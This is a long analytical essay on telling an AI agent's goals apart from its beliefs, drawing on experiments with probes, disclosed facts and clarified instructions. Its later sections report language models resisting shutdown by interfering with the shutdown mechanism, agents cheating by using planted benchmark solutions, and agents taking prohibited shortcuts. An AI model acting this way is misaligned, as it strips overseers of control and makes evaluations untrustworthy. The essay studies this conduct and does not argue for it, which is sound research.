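If an agent's first guess is wrong, repeating it loses 20 points. On average, guessing at random from then on loses about 8.8 points, and ruling out each wrong label loses 5 if the remaining nine labels are equally likely. These policies all score the same on images the agent has learned perfectly, so performance in training provides no basis for selecting one over another.

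Repeating a failed action is weak evidence of a goal unless the agent can remember its failures. An observer who watched the DQN call a shirt a coat twenty times might conclude that it was trying to say "coat", but it trained on the same rewards as an agent that would have moved on after one mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues also derive the best policy for an agent without memory, which is random. If only the number of wrong guesses matters, the agent should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label. With two candidates at 80% and 20%, it should pick the more likely one two-thirds of the time. This complicates the model of noisy rationality, in which $\beta$ represents randomness separately from belief. An agent that follows the square-root rule chooses more randomly when it is less sure, so an observer who fits a single $\beta$ to all its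 choices will attribute some of the randomness caused by its uncertainty to carelessness.

### Exploring a world that is already visible

The mathematics behind the epistemic POMDP is older than the paper. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) describes it as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a model of acting while unsure which environment one is in, with the emphasis shifted to performance at test time. *Reflect-then-Plan* and several other works have since built agents based on the idea.

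Ghosh and colleagues' method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, to roughly approximate the posterior, and penalises differences between them. They tested it on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. With 200 training levels, it scored higher on new levels than a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth.

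In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023), the agent follows its reward-seeking policies when they agree and otherwise switches to a policy trained only to visit as many different places as possible. It solved 83% of new mazes after training on 200, compared with 66% for the previous best method. The gap between training and test performance was 1.7% for the exploring policy and 38.8% for one trained on reward, so exploration carried over to new mazes much better than reward-seeking did. However, the exploring policy learns to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode, so an observer who saw only the exploratory stretches of a run would infer almost the opposite of the whole agent's purpose.

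The same issue arises when an agent learns from a fixed set of records. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, used records of a gambling machine with two arms, in which nobody had ever pulled the second arm. The first arm paid out half the time. An agent that maximised its average reward over the plausible machines briefly tried the second arm and then settled on whichever was better. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always pulled the first. Neither agent's choice shows a liking for an arm, because the reward-maximising agent's early pulls of the second arm were epistemic actions, and the penalised agent would have stayed with the first arm even if the second had paid more. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*,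 argue that agents which will keep adapting after training should have memory and explore, even in fully observable environments.

For language models, the new situation is a new prompt. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applies the framework of Ghosh and colleagues by treating the reward for each possible answer as the unknown. Even when the problem is stated completely, it may still be uncertain which line of reasoning will succeed. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets backtracking, such as writing that a step should be reconsidered, as exploration under this uncertainty. Its simplest example has four equally likely answers, one of which earns a reward of 1. A policy that cannot respond to feedback earns at most 1/4 on average, while one that rules out each failed answer eventually earns 1.

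*ECHO* (2026) distinguishes this kind of doubt, which concerns hypotheses inside a chain of reasoning, from doubt about outside facts, which the agent can resolve only by getting evidence. Glass doors remove only doubt about outside facts.

However, ordinary training may not produce the behaviour that the epistemic POMDP prescribes. In every practice zoo, the robot that follows the map beats the robot that peeks. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policy for reasoning never backtracks if the training objective treats the environment as known and extra steps lose reward. That policy can memorise the solutions it found during training. They acknowledge that backtracking may still appear if a model can use unlimited text without penalty.

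An experimenter who sees a needless trip to the lamp should therefore ask how the agent trained. Self-doubt is a more plausible explanation if the agent practised on situations it couldn't fully predict than if it practised on a fixed set until it was perfect. The experimenter can also compare the agent's behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar diagrams. If doubt about the diagram causes the trips, they should be rarer on familiar ones. If the cause is a habit or a liking for the lamp, the difference should be smaller. However, trips may also be rarer on a familiar diagram because the agent has memorised a direct route.

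### Reading a map from a model's activations

Another approach is to look inside the agent for its picture of the world. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B on their fully visible grids. They used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. Given the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and the coordinates of one square, the probe predicted what that square contained, such as a wall, open space, the goal or the agent. Repeating this for every square gave a decoded map.

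The probe labelled about 70% to 75% of squares correctly, with a peak of 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide, where a simpler linear probe labelled 39.1% correctly. The decoded maps were blurred, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal or the agent, and they showed walls poorly. But the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones, even on the largest grids.

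The researchers then computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that a substantial share of the failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

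The 57.9% figure shows that many of the mistakes are compatible with pursuing the goal on a mistaken map, but not that the mistaken map caused them. Some wrong moves will match a wrong map by chance. If the map has one best direction out of four at random, it will match a given mistake a quarter of the time, and if it has two, half the time. Grids with few walls often have two best directions, while mazes without loops have only one. Consistent with this, the figure was 88.4% on the grids with the fewest walls that produced any mistakes, and 37.4% in the densest mazes. The paper gives no chance rate for comparison, but one could be estimated by scoring the same mistakes on maps with errors of the same size in random directions.

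The decoded map also fits the model's behaviour less well than the true grid does. About 87% of moves were optimal on the true grid, compared with the 82.5% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues also report how often moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, and combining these rates gives an approximate breakdown of all moves:

| Move was optimal on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
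|---|---|---|
| Both the true grid and the decoded map | 89% | 66% |
| The true grid only | 9% | 13% |
| The decoded map only | 1% | 13% |
| Neither | 1% | 8% |

If the decoded map were the model's actual belief, and the model acted on it, moves that fit either the decoded map or the true grid, but not both, should mostly fit the decoded map. On the small grids, these moves fit the true grid more than six times as often as the decoded map. On the large grids, they fit each about equally often. The model therefore seems to have had better information than the probe recovered, at least on the small grids.

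Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by keeping only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did, as would be expected if the model acts on an imprecise belief. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal, so the score could rise even if the extra candidates carried no information.

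They also tried to change the model's behaviour by patching its activations. They ran the model on two 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it only at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens comes close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about which internal picture the model uses. The map probe read different tokens at the end of the prompt. The model may store a rough map there but still rely on the written grid when it chooses a move.

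The probes cannot explain why the same model made a detour for a useless key, because "key" was not one of their labels. They do show that the map recoverable from a model can be rough even when the grid is visible, which is a reason to measure the model's beliefs instead of assuming they match the input.

### Checking what the agent believes

In the two-door example, a manipulation check has to measure how sure the agent is of the apple's position just before it decides whether to visit the lamp. This measure can't depend on the visit it will help to explain, because inferring from a visit that the agent was unsure requires assuming that it wants the apple, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

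Some common measures of uncertainty fail this requirement. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) estimates how unsure a policy is by running its network many times with random units switched off and measuring how much the output varies. This is useful for deciding when the policy needs help. For an agent at the lamp, however, steady output would show only that the agent is sure to visit the lamp, not whether it knows where the apple is.

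A measure can also be independent of the action and still not describe the agent. Ni, Derman and colleagues trained separate models on the gambling records and measured how much their predictions differed. They differed about ten times more for the arm that nobody had pulled. This disagreement reflects the uncertainty left by the records. But the agent that tried the second arm and the agent that refused to had the same records, so the measure can't show how either agent interpreted that uncertainty.

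A probe measures the agent's belief without asking it anything, so the measurement doesn't disturb it. The experimenter can take a reading on the same run, before the agent acts. But researchers train the probe to predict the true state, so a wrong label may reflect either the agent's mistaken belief or the probe's failure to extract a correct one. The gap between 39.1% and 75.7% for two probes on the same grids shows how much the result depends on the probe.

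When the probe is applied also matters, because it may pick up the agent's decision along with its belief. In a separate test, Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before it had reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards, where chance is 25%. A map read after reasoning would therefore be a poor choice for explaining that move, and even a map read beforehand may also reflect the plan.

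Direct questions are easier to use with people and language models. The experimenter asks which door hides the apple and how sure the agent is. But the question may lead the agent to work out something it would otherwise have overlooked, or suggest that the location is in doubt. With a language model, the experimenter can avoid affecting the action by copying the conversation just before the choice, questioning one copy and letting the other act. The answer may still differ from the belief that guides the action, because the copy that answers has a different task and may reason more carefully.

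In a prediction task, the agent has to use its belief for something other than the action under study. The experimenter can remove the lamp and see which door the agent opens, which also works for agents that have no language. To measure how sure the agent is, the experimenter can ask for a probability $q$ that the apple is on the left, and award $1-(1-q)^2$ points if it is there and $1-q^2$ if it isn't. An agent that wants points does best by reporting its true belief. The weakness of these tasks is that their results also depend on the agent's goals. A lamp-lover that cares about neither apples nor points may open doors at random, and the experimenter would then mistake its indifference for ignorance.

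Whichever method the experimenter uses, the apple-seeker's choice depends on its confidence, which can't be reliably inferred from its accuracy. An agent may doubt itself even if it reads every diagram correctly, or feel no doubt while misreading one in five. Counting correct doors therefore can't show that $p$ is above 0.9, the point at which the lamp stops being worthwhile. Even showing that accuracy is above 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take 29 correct doors in a row.

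The experimenter can test the measure in conditions where the right answer is known. With opaque doors, no diagram and even odds, it should give about 0.5. With a diagram that the agent has practised many times, it should give close to 1. If the measure can't separate those two cases, a high reading doesn't establish that the agent knows where the apple is when the diagram is unfamiliar or when the experimenter has told the agent the location.

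## Telling the agent the hidden facts beforehand

An experimenter can also leave the doors opaque and tell the agent where the apple is before the trial starts, a control called disclosure. The agent sees the same closed doors whether or not it knows what is behind them, so the comparison avoids many of the problems that arise when a complete map replaces a partial one. But disclosure depends on the agent receiving the fact, believing it and remembering it until it chooses.

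### Five ways to disclose a fact

The experimenter can tell the agent a hidden fact through a cue, a practice run, a document or a line in the prompt. If the agent is a language model, the experimenter can also train it on texts that state the fact. These methods fail in different ways.

| Route | Does the agent receive the fact? | Does it believe the fact? | Does it remember the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
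| A cue, such as a card on the correct door | Only if it notices the card and knows what it means | It depends on how reliable such cards have been | It has no need to if the card stays up |
| A practice run with the apple in the same place | Yes, if it finds the apple | Yes, but it may suspect that the apple has moved since | Only if it has memory across runs |
| A document in the environment | Only if it finds the document and takes it in | It depends on who seems to have written it | Usually, and it can read the document again |
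| A line in the prompt | The line always reaches its input | Often, but not deeply | It may lose track of the line in a long task |
| Training on texts that state the fact | Usually, after many examples | Often deeply | Yes, in its weights |

Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared ways of giving language models new facts. They count a belief as deep if the model uses it in related problems (such as estimates several steps removed from the fact), keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge. Training on synthetic documents often produced deep beliefs, while simple prompting did not. Even with this training, beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle.

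A shallow belief may be enough for the two-door example, where the agent needs the fact for one choice a few steps later. It is less reliable in a long task where the agent has time to question the fact or must combine it with others. Training the agent on documents about the fact changes the model's weights, so it may alter the agent's habits or goals along with its belief. To check for this, the experimenter can train a second copy on similar documents about something irrelevant.

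A practice run can teach the agent more than the apple's location. If the agent passes the lamp on its way to the apple during practice, it may later repeat the whole route out of habit.

### Why an agent may still look

As with glass doors, if the agent stops visiting the lamp after it is told the hidden facts, its earlier visits were probably instrumental, made to find the apple. If it keeps visiting, it may like the lamp or be acting out of habit, but it may also want the apple and distrust what the experimenter told it.

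Distrust does not have to be strong to keep an apple-seeker at the lamp. Suppose the experimenter names the left door, and the agent thinks there is a probability $h$ that the experimenter knows where the apple is. Otherwise, it assumes, the experimenter is naming a door at random. Its belief that the apple is on the left is then

$$p = h + \frac{1-h}{2} = \frac{1+h}{2}$$

Checking the lamp is worthwhile when $p$ is below 0.9, so the agent checks it whenever $h$ is below 0.8. An agent that believes there is a one-in-four chance of a random answer will therefore check the lamp on every such trial, just as the lamp-lover does.

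Experience with the source can distinguish the two explanations. An apple-seeker that starts with a uniform prior over the source's accuracy, and then receives $n$ correct messages and no false ones, expects the next message to be right with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. This passes 0.9 after nine correct messages, and the agent should then stop checking. If the experimenter later gives a false message and the agent discovers this, it should start checking again. An agent that checks because it likes the lamp should not change in either way. A habit of checking might fade over the same trials, but there is no reason to expect it to return after a false message.

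The experimenter can also add a small window that shows where the apple is for the same loss of 1 point. An agent that only wants to verify the message has no reason to prefer the lamp to the window, while an agent that likes the lamp itself still goes to the lamp.

### Knowing what one likes

From an early age, people treat a knowledgeable agent's choice as better evidence of preference than a naive agent's. In *Beliefs about desires*, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds two puppets that had both chosen the same unfamiliar fruit, such as a rambutan. Only one puppet had tasted the fruits on offer before. One puppet then said "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!", and all 16 children thought the knowledgeable puppet had said "Yum!" In a second group, the experimenter said only that one puppet had changed its mind after a bite, and 15 of 16 children thought it was the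 naive one.

The researchers then reversed the questions. When children heard which puppet had disliked the fruit, 12 of 16 inferred that it was the naive puppet, the one new to the fruit, and a repeat with 16 more children gave the same result. When they heard which puppet had changed its mind, 13 of 16 inferred that it was the naive one. The samples were small, and the children always had to choose between two puppets. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also point out that children may expect naive agents to enjoy exploring, which would explain the answers about changes of mind even if the children made no judgement about disappointing fruit.

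Both puppets knew which fruit they were choosing, but one didn't know whether it would like the taste. Similarly, an agent that knows where the apple is may open the door to find out what apples are like, and an observer would then overestimate how much it wants them. A practice run in which the agent eats an apple prevents this error, which is an advantage over just stating the apple's location in the prompt.

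### Solutions left in plain view

Giving a language model agent the facts in a document often fails before the question of whether the agent believes them arises. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments of three benchmarks, a method they call solution injection. In Terminal-Bench, which contains varied command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which contains real software faults to fix, they put a file named "solution" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, which contains errands such as managing email through simulated apps, they added a command to the help page, with a note that it returns the complete solution to the task.

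They measured two things. Discovery means that a command the agent ran brought the solution to its attention, for instance by listing the file. Interaction means that the agent ran a command referring to the solution, such as one that opens or executes it. Each agent attempted each task $n = 10$ times. If $c$ of those attempts interacted with the solution, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts did so, averaged over tasks, is

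$$\text{interaction@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The formula for discovery is the same. At $k = 1$ each measure is simply the share of attempts:

| Model | Terminal-Bench: discovery / interaction | SWE-Bench: discovery / interaction | AppWorld: discovery / interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
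| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

Agents in AppWorld were prompted to open the help page before starting, so the high discovery rates there reflect following this instruction more than exploring. Even so, GPT-OSS-120B almost never used a command described as giving the whole answer. The solutions raised its success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but by only 2.6 percentage points on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

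An experimenter therefore can't assume that the agent knows a fact just because the agent was shown it. Suppose a note beside the doors gives the apple's location, and the agent walks past the note to the lamp. The agent may want the apple but not have taken in the note. In that case, an experimenter who assumed it had would wrongly conclude that it wanted the lamp. A manipulation check after the note would catch this error.

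The agent's tools affected how often it interacted with a solution. On SWE-Bench, the researchers compared a basic command line with the same command line plus a file editor, using two models and two scaffolds (the programs that pass commands and results between a model and its environment). Among runs that discovered the solution, the editor reduced interaction in all four combinations of model and scaffold. Across all runs, interaction fell by about half with the SWE-agent scaffold, from 16.0% to 8.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 11.1% to 5.4% for a fine-tuned Command A. It fell less with Terminus, from 17.4% to 11.3% and from 21.5% to 19.0%, respectively.

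Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with an editor starts editing instead of first examining its surroundings. But a better-equipped agent may also have less use for a ready-made solution. With SWE-agent, the editor raised GPT-OSS-120B's success on the original benchmark from 5.8% to 50.8%, so the agent had much less to gain from such a solution.

But greater ability doesn't always reduce interaction. When the researchers raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, it solved more tasks and more often used the solutions it found. On Terminal-Bench, interaction among runs that had discovered the solution rose from 17.7% to 36.7% to 45.7%. On SWE-Bench, interaction across all runs rose from 0.8% at low effort to 17.4% at high effort. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every level.

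The Terminal-Bench results also depend on the standard prompt, which told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. GPT-OSS-120B interacted with the solution in 37.1% of runs with this prompt and 23.1% with a plain one. Some of the interaction therefore came from following the instruction, although the agent failed to follow it in most runs.

In a further set of Terminal-Bench tests, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B the same help by different routes:

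| How the solution reached the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No solution available | 44.5% |
| As a file in the working directory | 55.9% |
| As a file, with a message on discovery asking whether anything seen so far could be relevant | 60.0% |
| As text inserted into the agent's first step of reasoning | 61.7% |
| As text in the task prompt | 76.3% |
| As a file, with an instruction in the prompt to run it | 81.7% |

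The information clearly helped most when it was in the prompt. Partial disclosure could even hurt performance. When the researchers encrypted the solution and left a hint explaining how to decrypt it, the agent solved only 37.9% of tasks, fewer than when it was given no solution.

### Overlooking a solution or declining to use it

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack environmental curiosity, which they define as the capability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. But an agent might also leave a solution alone because it thinks using it would be cheating. The prompts gave it some reason to think so. They mentioned grading and told the agent to complete the task "all by yourself", although the rest of that sentence is about not asking the user for help.

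The researchers checked two other explanations. The first was that agents suspected a trap. GLM-4.7 read the reasoning that followed each discovery in runs where the agent never touched the solution, and found no such suspicion. In between 50% and 99.6% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent never mentioned the solution. The second explanation was that agents were unable to use a solution, but success rose when the researchers supplied it in the prompt or ordered the agent to run it.

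Neither check directly tests whether the agent thought using the solution was improper. GLM-4.7 had no category for that reason. It would probably have classified an agent that wrote that it ought to do its own work as preferring its own approach, a category that covered at most 4.9% of the runs for any model and benchmark. An agent that avoided the solution without giving a reason would have counted as not mentioning it. A user who supplies a solution or orders the agent to run it also gives permission to use it, so the rise in success fits either explanation.

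Other results in the paper make it unlikely that the agent ignored the solution in most of the Terminal-Bench runs because it thought using it would be improper. The researchers also named the file "README", the usual name for a project's introductory notes, which gave an agent with such scruples no reason to avoid it. GPT-OSS-120B interacted with the file in 37.5% of runs, almost the same rate as before. On 82.5% of tasks, the agent interacted with the solution in at least one of its ten attempts, which looks more like inconsistent attention than avoidance on principle. The evidence is weaker for AppWorld, where the command's description made its purpose plain and the researchers didn't test a neutral wording.

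More recent agents often use planted answers even when the task makes it clear that they shouldn't. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents assignments that called for independent work, such as designing a protein for a manager's assessment, and left clues to a reference answer in the workspace. They counted an agent as cheating if it tried to use the answer, but not if it only found the clue. Averaged over ten task categories, one of which measures bias towards the user's views rather than use of planted answers, scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models and acted on fewer of those they found. The low interaction rates of GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7 may therefore not hold for current agents.

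Phan and colleagues also found that reminding agents to submit their own work, or not to cheat, could substantially reduce cheating, although one model cheated more when reminded to submit its own work. A sense of impropriety can therefore influence some agents. To measure its influence on solution injection, an experimenter could tell one group of agents that they may use any existing solution, and omit this from another group's instructions. If a sense of impropriety had held agents back, the permission should increase interaction with the solution most among those that noticed it. The permission should not mention the file, since that would also draw attention to it.

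Even if agents overlook solutions, "lack of curiosity" may be a misleading name for the failure. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) proposes reserving the word for systems that choose actions to improve their predictions about the environment. One test it suggests is whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task. A complete solution is so useful for the task that even an agent with no curiosity in this sense should open it. Solution injection therefore measures whether agents exploit valuable information, but it is weak evidence of whether they value information for its own sake.

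### Disclosing the scoring rule

The hidden fact may be how an evaluation is scored. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand the automatic scorer, not to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents wrongly believed the scorer would fail them if they had clearly cheated.

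Telling a matched group of agents the true rule could have tested why the agents were interested in the scorer. Agents that were only unsure what would count as a pass should have lost interest once they were told, provided they believed the statement. Continued interest would have suggested that they distrusted it, found the scorer interesting in itself, or wanted technical details that the statement left out. The comparison could also have shown how much of the agents' behaviour depended on the mistaken belief. It could not have shown whether they meant to pass honestly, because an honest agent also benefits from knowing how its work will be scored.

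### What else a disclosed fact conveys

Telling an agent a fact can change more than its belief about that fact. If the experimenter says that the apple is on the left, the agent may take this as a hint to go there. An agent that likes the lamp but tries to do what the experimenter seems to want would then skip the lamp, and its earlier visits to the lamp would look like part of a search for the apple. The experimenter can reduce this risk by saying instead that the right-hand door is empty. This reveals the apple's location just as fully, but an agent that simply goes to whichever door the experimenter mentions will open the empty one.

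Telling an agent a fact can also change what it thinks it is allowed to do. For example, an agent that has avoided a file may start using it once the prompt describes its contents, because the user evidently knows about the file and has not objected.

The agent may also conclude that it is in a test, since people seldom volunteer the location of hidden things without a reason. Some evidence suggests that this suspicion affects agents' reasoning more than their actions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports, from an exploratory analysis of agents that cheated on programming tasks, that mentioning an auditor changed what some of them thought about more than what they did. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less in episodes where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. But agents may become suspicious mainly when the opportunity to cheat is blatant,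 and blatant opportunities may also attract more cheating, so the comparison could hide a deterrent effect of suspicion.

A neutral message helps separate these effects from the effect of knowledge. It appears in the same place and style as the informative message, but tells agents only that the apple is behind one of the two doors, which they already know. Suppose agents visit the lamp in 90% of trials with no message, 75% with the neutral message and 20% with the informative one. Receiving any message about the doors accounts for 15 points of the fall, and the other 55 come from what the informative message adds. Those 55 points still include the effect of any hint in the message's wording, so the experimenter should tell some agents which door hides the apple and others which door is empty.

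## Clarifying what the agent has been asked to do

An apple-seeker that knows where the apple is may still stop at the lamp because it suspects that the experimenter wants the lamp checked. The experimenter can remove this doubt by telling the agent that only the apple counts and that looking at the lamp is optional. The apple-seeker should then go straight to the door, while the lamp-lover should still stop at the lamp.

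Ordering the agent not to visit the lamp would be a worse control than clarifying the task, because an obedient agent that likes the lamp would then walk past it, just as an apple-seeking agent does. A clarification tells the agent what the experimenter already wanted, while a command also gives it a reason to act against its own preferences. Most instructions partly clarify and partly command, which is why researchers disagree about what a series of experiments on shutting down language models has shown.

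### A maths task with a shutdown notice

Palisade Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, gave language models a short set of simple maths problems to solve on a sandboxed computer. Partway through, a notice warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. A model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the set. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism and so kept going.

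OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown. When the prompt included the words "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 resisted in 7 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction every time.

Some commenters objected that the models had received conflicting instructions, since they could not both allow the shutdown and finish the problems. Palisade therefore wrote four clearer versions. The first told the model to allow shutdown even if it had not completed the task, and the second made shutdown an explicit exception to the instruction to submit answers. The third added capital letters and "YOU MUST", and the fourth gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but codex-mini still resisted in 47% of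 runs under the first version. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 12 in 100, because Palisade had also changed the set-up in ways that increased resistance. Resistance rose most when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

The fullest results come from Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in between 88% and 95% of runs, as Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 was much less responsive. The table combines Thorstad's figures for it with those in Ukranews' *Grok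 is the most stubborn*:

| Instruction given to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| None about shutdown | 93% |
| In the user's message: allow shutdown | 72% |
| In the user's message: allow it even if it interrupts the task | 67% |
| In the user's message: allow it ahead of any other instruction | 2% |
| In the system prompt: allow shutdown | 97% |

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* presents stricter wording as the reason Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97%. But the 97% comes from placing the instruction in the system prompt, and the strictest wording in the user's message nearly eliminated resistance, which suggests that the placement caused the rise. Grok 4's results are therefore good evidence that an explicit instruction can fail, but not that clearer wording makes resistance worse.

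Schlatter and colleagues found the same kind of effect in other models, which were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. This is surprising, because OpenAI trains its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's. If doubt about priority were the only cause of resistance, giving the instruction more authority should have reduced it. Some models said they ignored the user's instruction because the developer's outranked it, but Palisade Research thinks this was probably a rationalisation, since the same model resisted even more when the instruction came from the developer. Moving the instruction also changed its position relative to the rest of the prompt. An experimenter could test whether rank or separation was responsible by keeping the task and the shutdown instruction together and moving both.

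### Making the priority explicit

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported it in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Each condition had 1,000 runs:

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To comply if a shutdown message appeared | 84% |
| That complying took priority over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
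| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The team also gave the last three conditions to o3 and o4-mini, and both complied in all 500 runs of each.

Google DeepMind counted any action except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including submitting answers early or saving them. The 7% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that the model resisted in the other 93%. Palisade counted only interference with the shutdown mechanism, so the two sets of rates can't be compared directly, although the effect of a prompt can be compared within each set.

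Besides changing the order of priority, the clarified prompt told Gemini to keep asking for problems. The researchers added this instruction because Gemini sometimes took no action after the notice, thinking that was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from this instruction, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Palisade's four wordings became more forceful but didn't explain which action counted as compliance. When Google DeepMind tried them in its environment, they worked less well than its own prompt. This is some evidence that models needed information as well as emphasis.

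A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which organises AI safety courses, later repeated both experiments on o4-mini with Palisade's code. With the instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs. The replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the wording of the problems together, so it can't show which change mattered. A sample of 100 could also miss a low rate of resistance, since a model that resists 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 runs. Neither Google DeepMind nor the BlueDot participant tested Grok 4, the model that most often resisted Palisade's instructions.

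Unclear instructions also affect newer models in more ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, office-like computing tasks that each offered a useful shortcut, such as spending another team's budget without approval. Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the policy clearly prohibited it, and about 10 more times when the policy was vague. But an agent may reasonably read a vague policy as allowing the shortcut, so the additional cases are not necessarily disobedience.

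### Is the preference absent or outweighed?

Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance in its environment. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or save its progress, which supports this conclusion. The team argues that its results make an intrinsic wish to survive less likely, but accepts that it could have missed a mild preference.

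One critic who commented on the post offered another explanation of the same data. Models may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not consider this a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of AI agent governance, similarly describes even the firmest instruction as one more consideration that a model weighs.

A small calculation shows how far the two explanations can be told apart. Suppose an agent gains 10 by doing what the user wants, and gives probability $q$ to the user wanting shutdown to come before the task. It also places a value $s$ on continuing to run. Allowing shutdown is worth $10q$ and carrying on is worth $10(1-q)+s$, so the agent carries on whenever

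$$q < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{20}$$

An agent with no interest in survival ($s = 0$) carries on if $q$ is below 0.5, and an agent with $s = 2$ carries on if $q$ is below 0.6. If a clear order raises $q$ to 0.99, both comply, as does any other agent with $s$ below 9.8. Full compliance therefore rules out a preference for survival strong enough to override the order but, like walking past the lamp, it hardly helps to distinguish a weak preference from none.

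The run in which shutdown came after the task does not settle the question either. Shutting down no longer conflicted with solving the maths problems, but the model still received an instruction to shut down. Complying was worth 10 and refusing only $s$, so a mild preference for survival would again have had no visible effect.

Palisade Research has some evidence that models respond to the prospect of shutdown itself. When it added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model tested. Google DeepMind's similar warning, about being wiped and replaced, had no effect when combined with a clear order of priority. This is what one would expect if an instruction outweighed a weaker preference. But the warning also makes the situation more dramatic, and Palisade thinks the models probably recognised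 it as fiction. A model might have resisted because the prompt read like a story in which an AI fights for its life.

Palisade favours a third explanation. Live Science quotes its view that reinforcement learning probably teaches some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. A model with this habit would resist a shutdown that interrupted its work, even if it understood the instruction and placed no value on survival. The habit would explain why some models disobeyed explicit orders, and why no model in Google DeepMind's experiment resisted after finishing the task. It does not obviously explain the effect of the "never run again" warning.

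### Wordings that would separate the explanations

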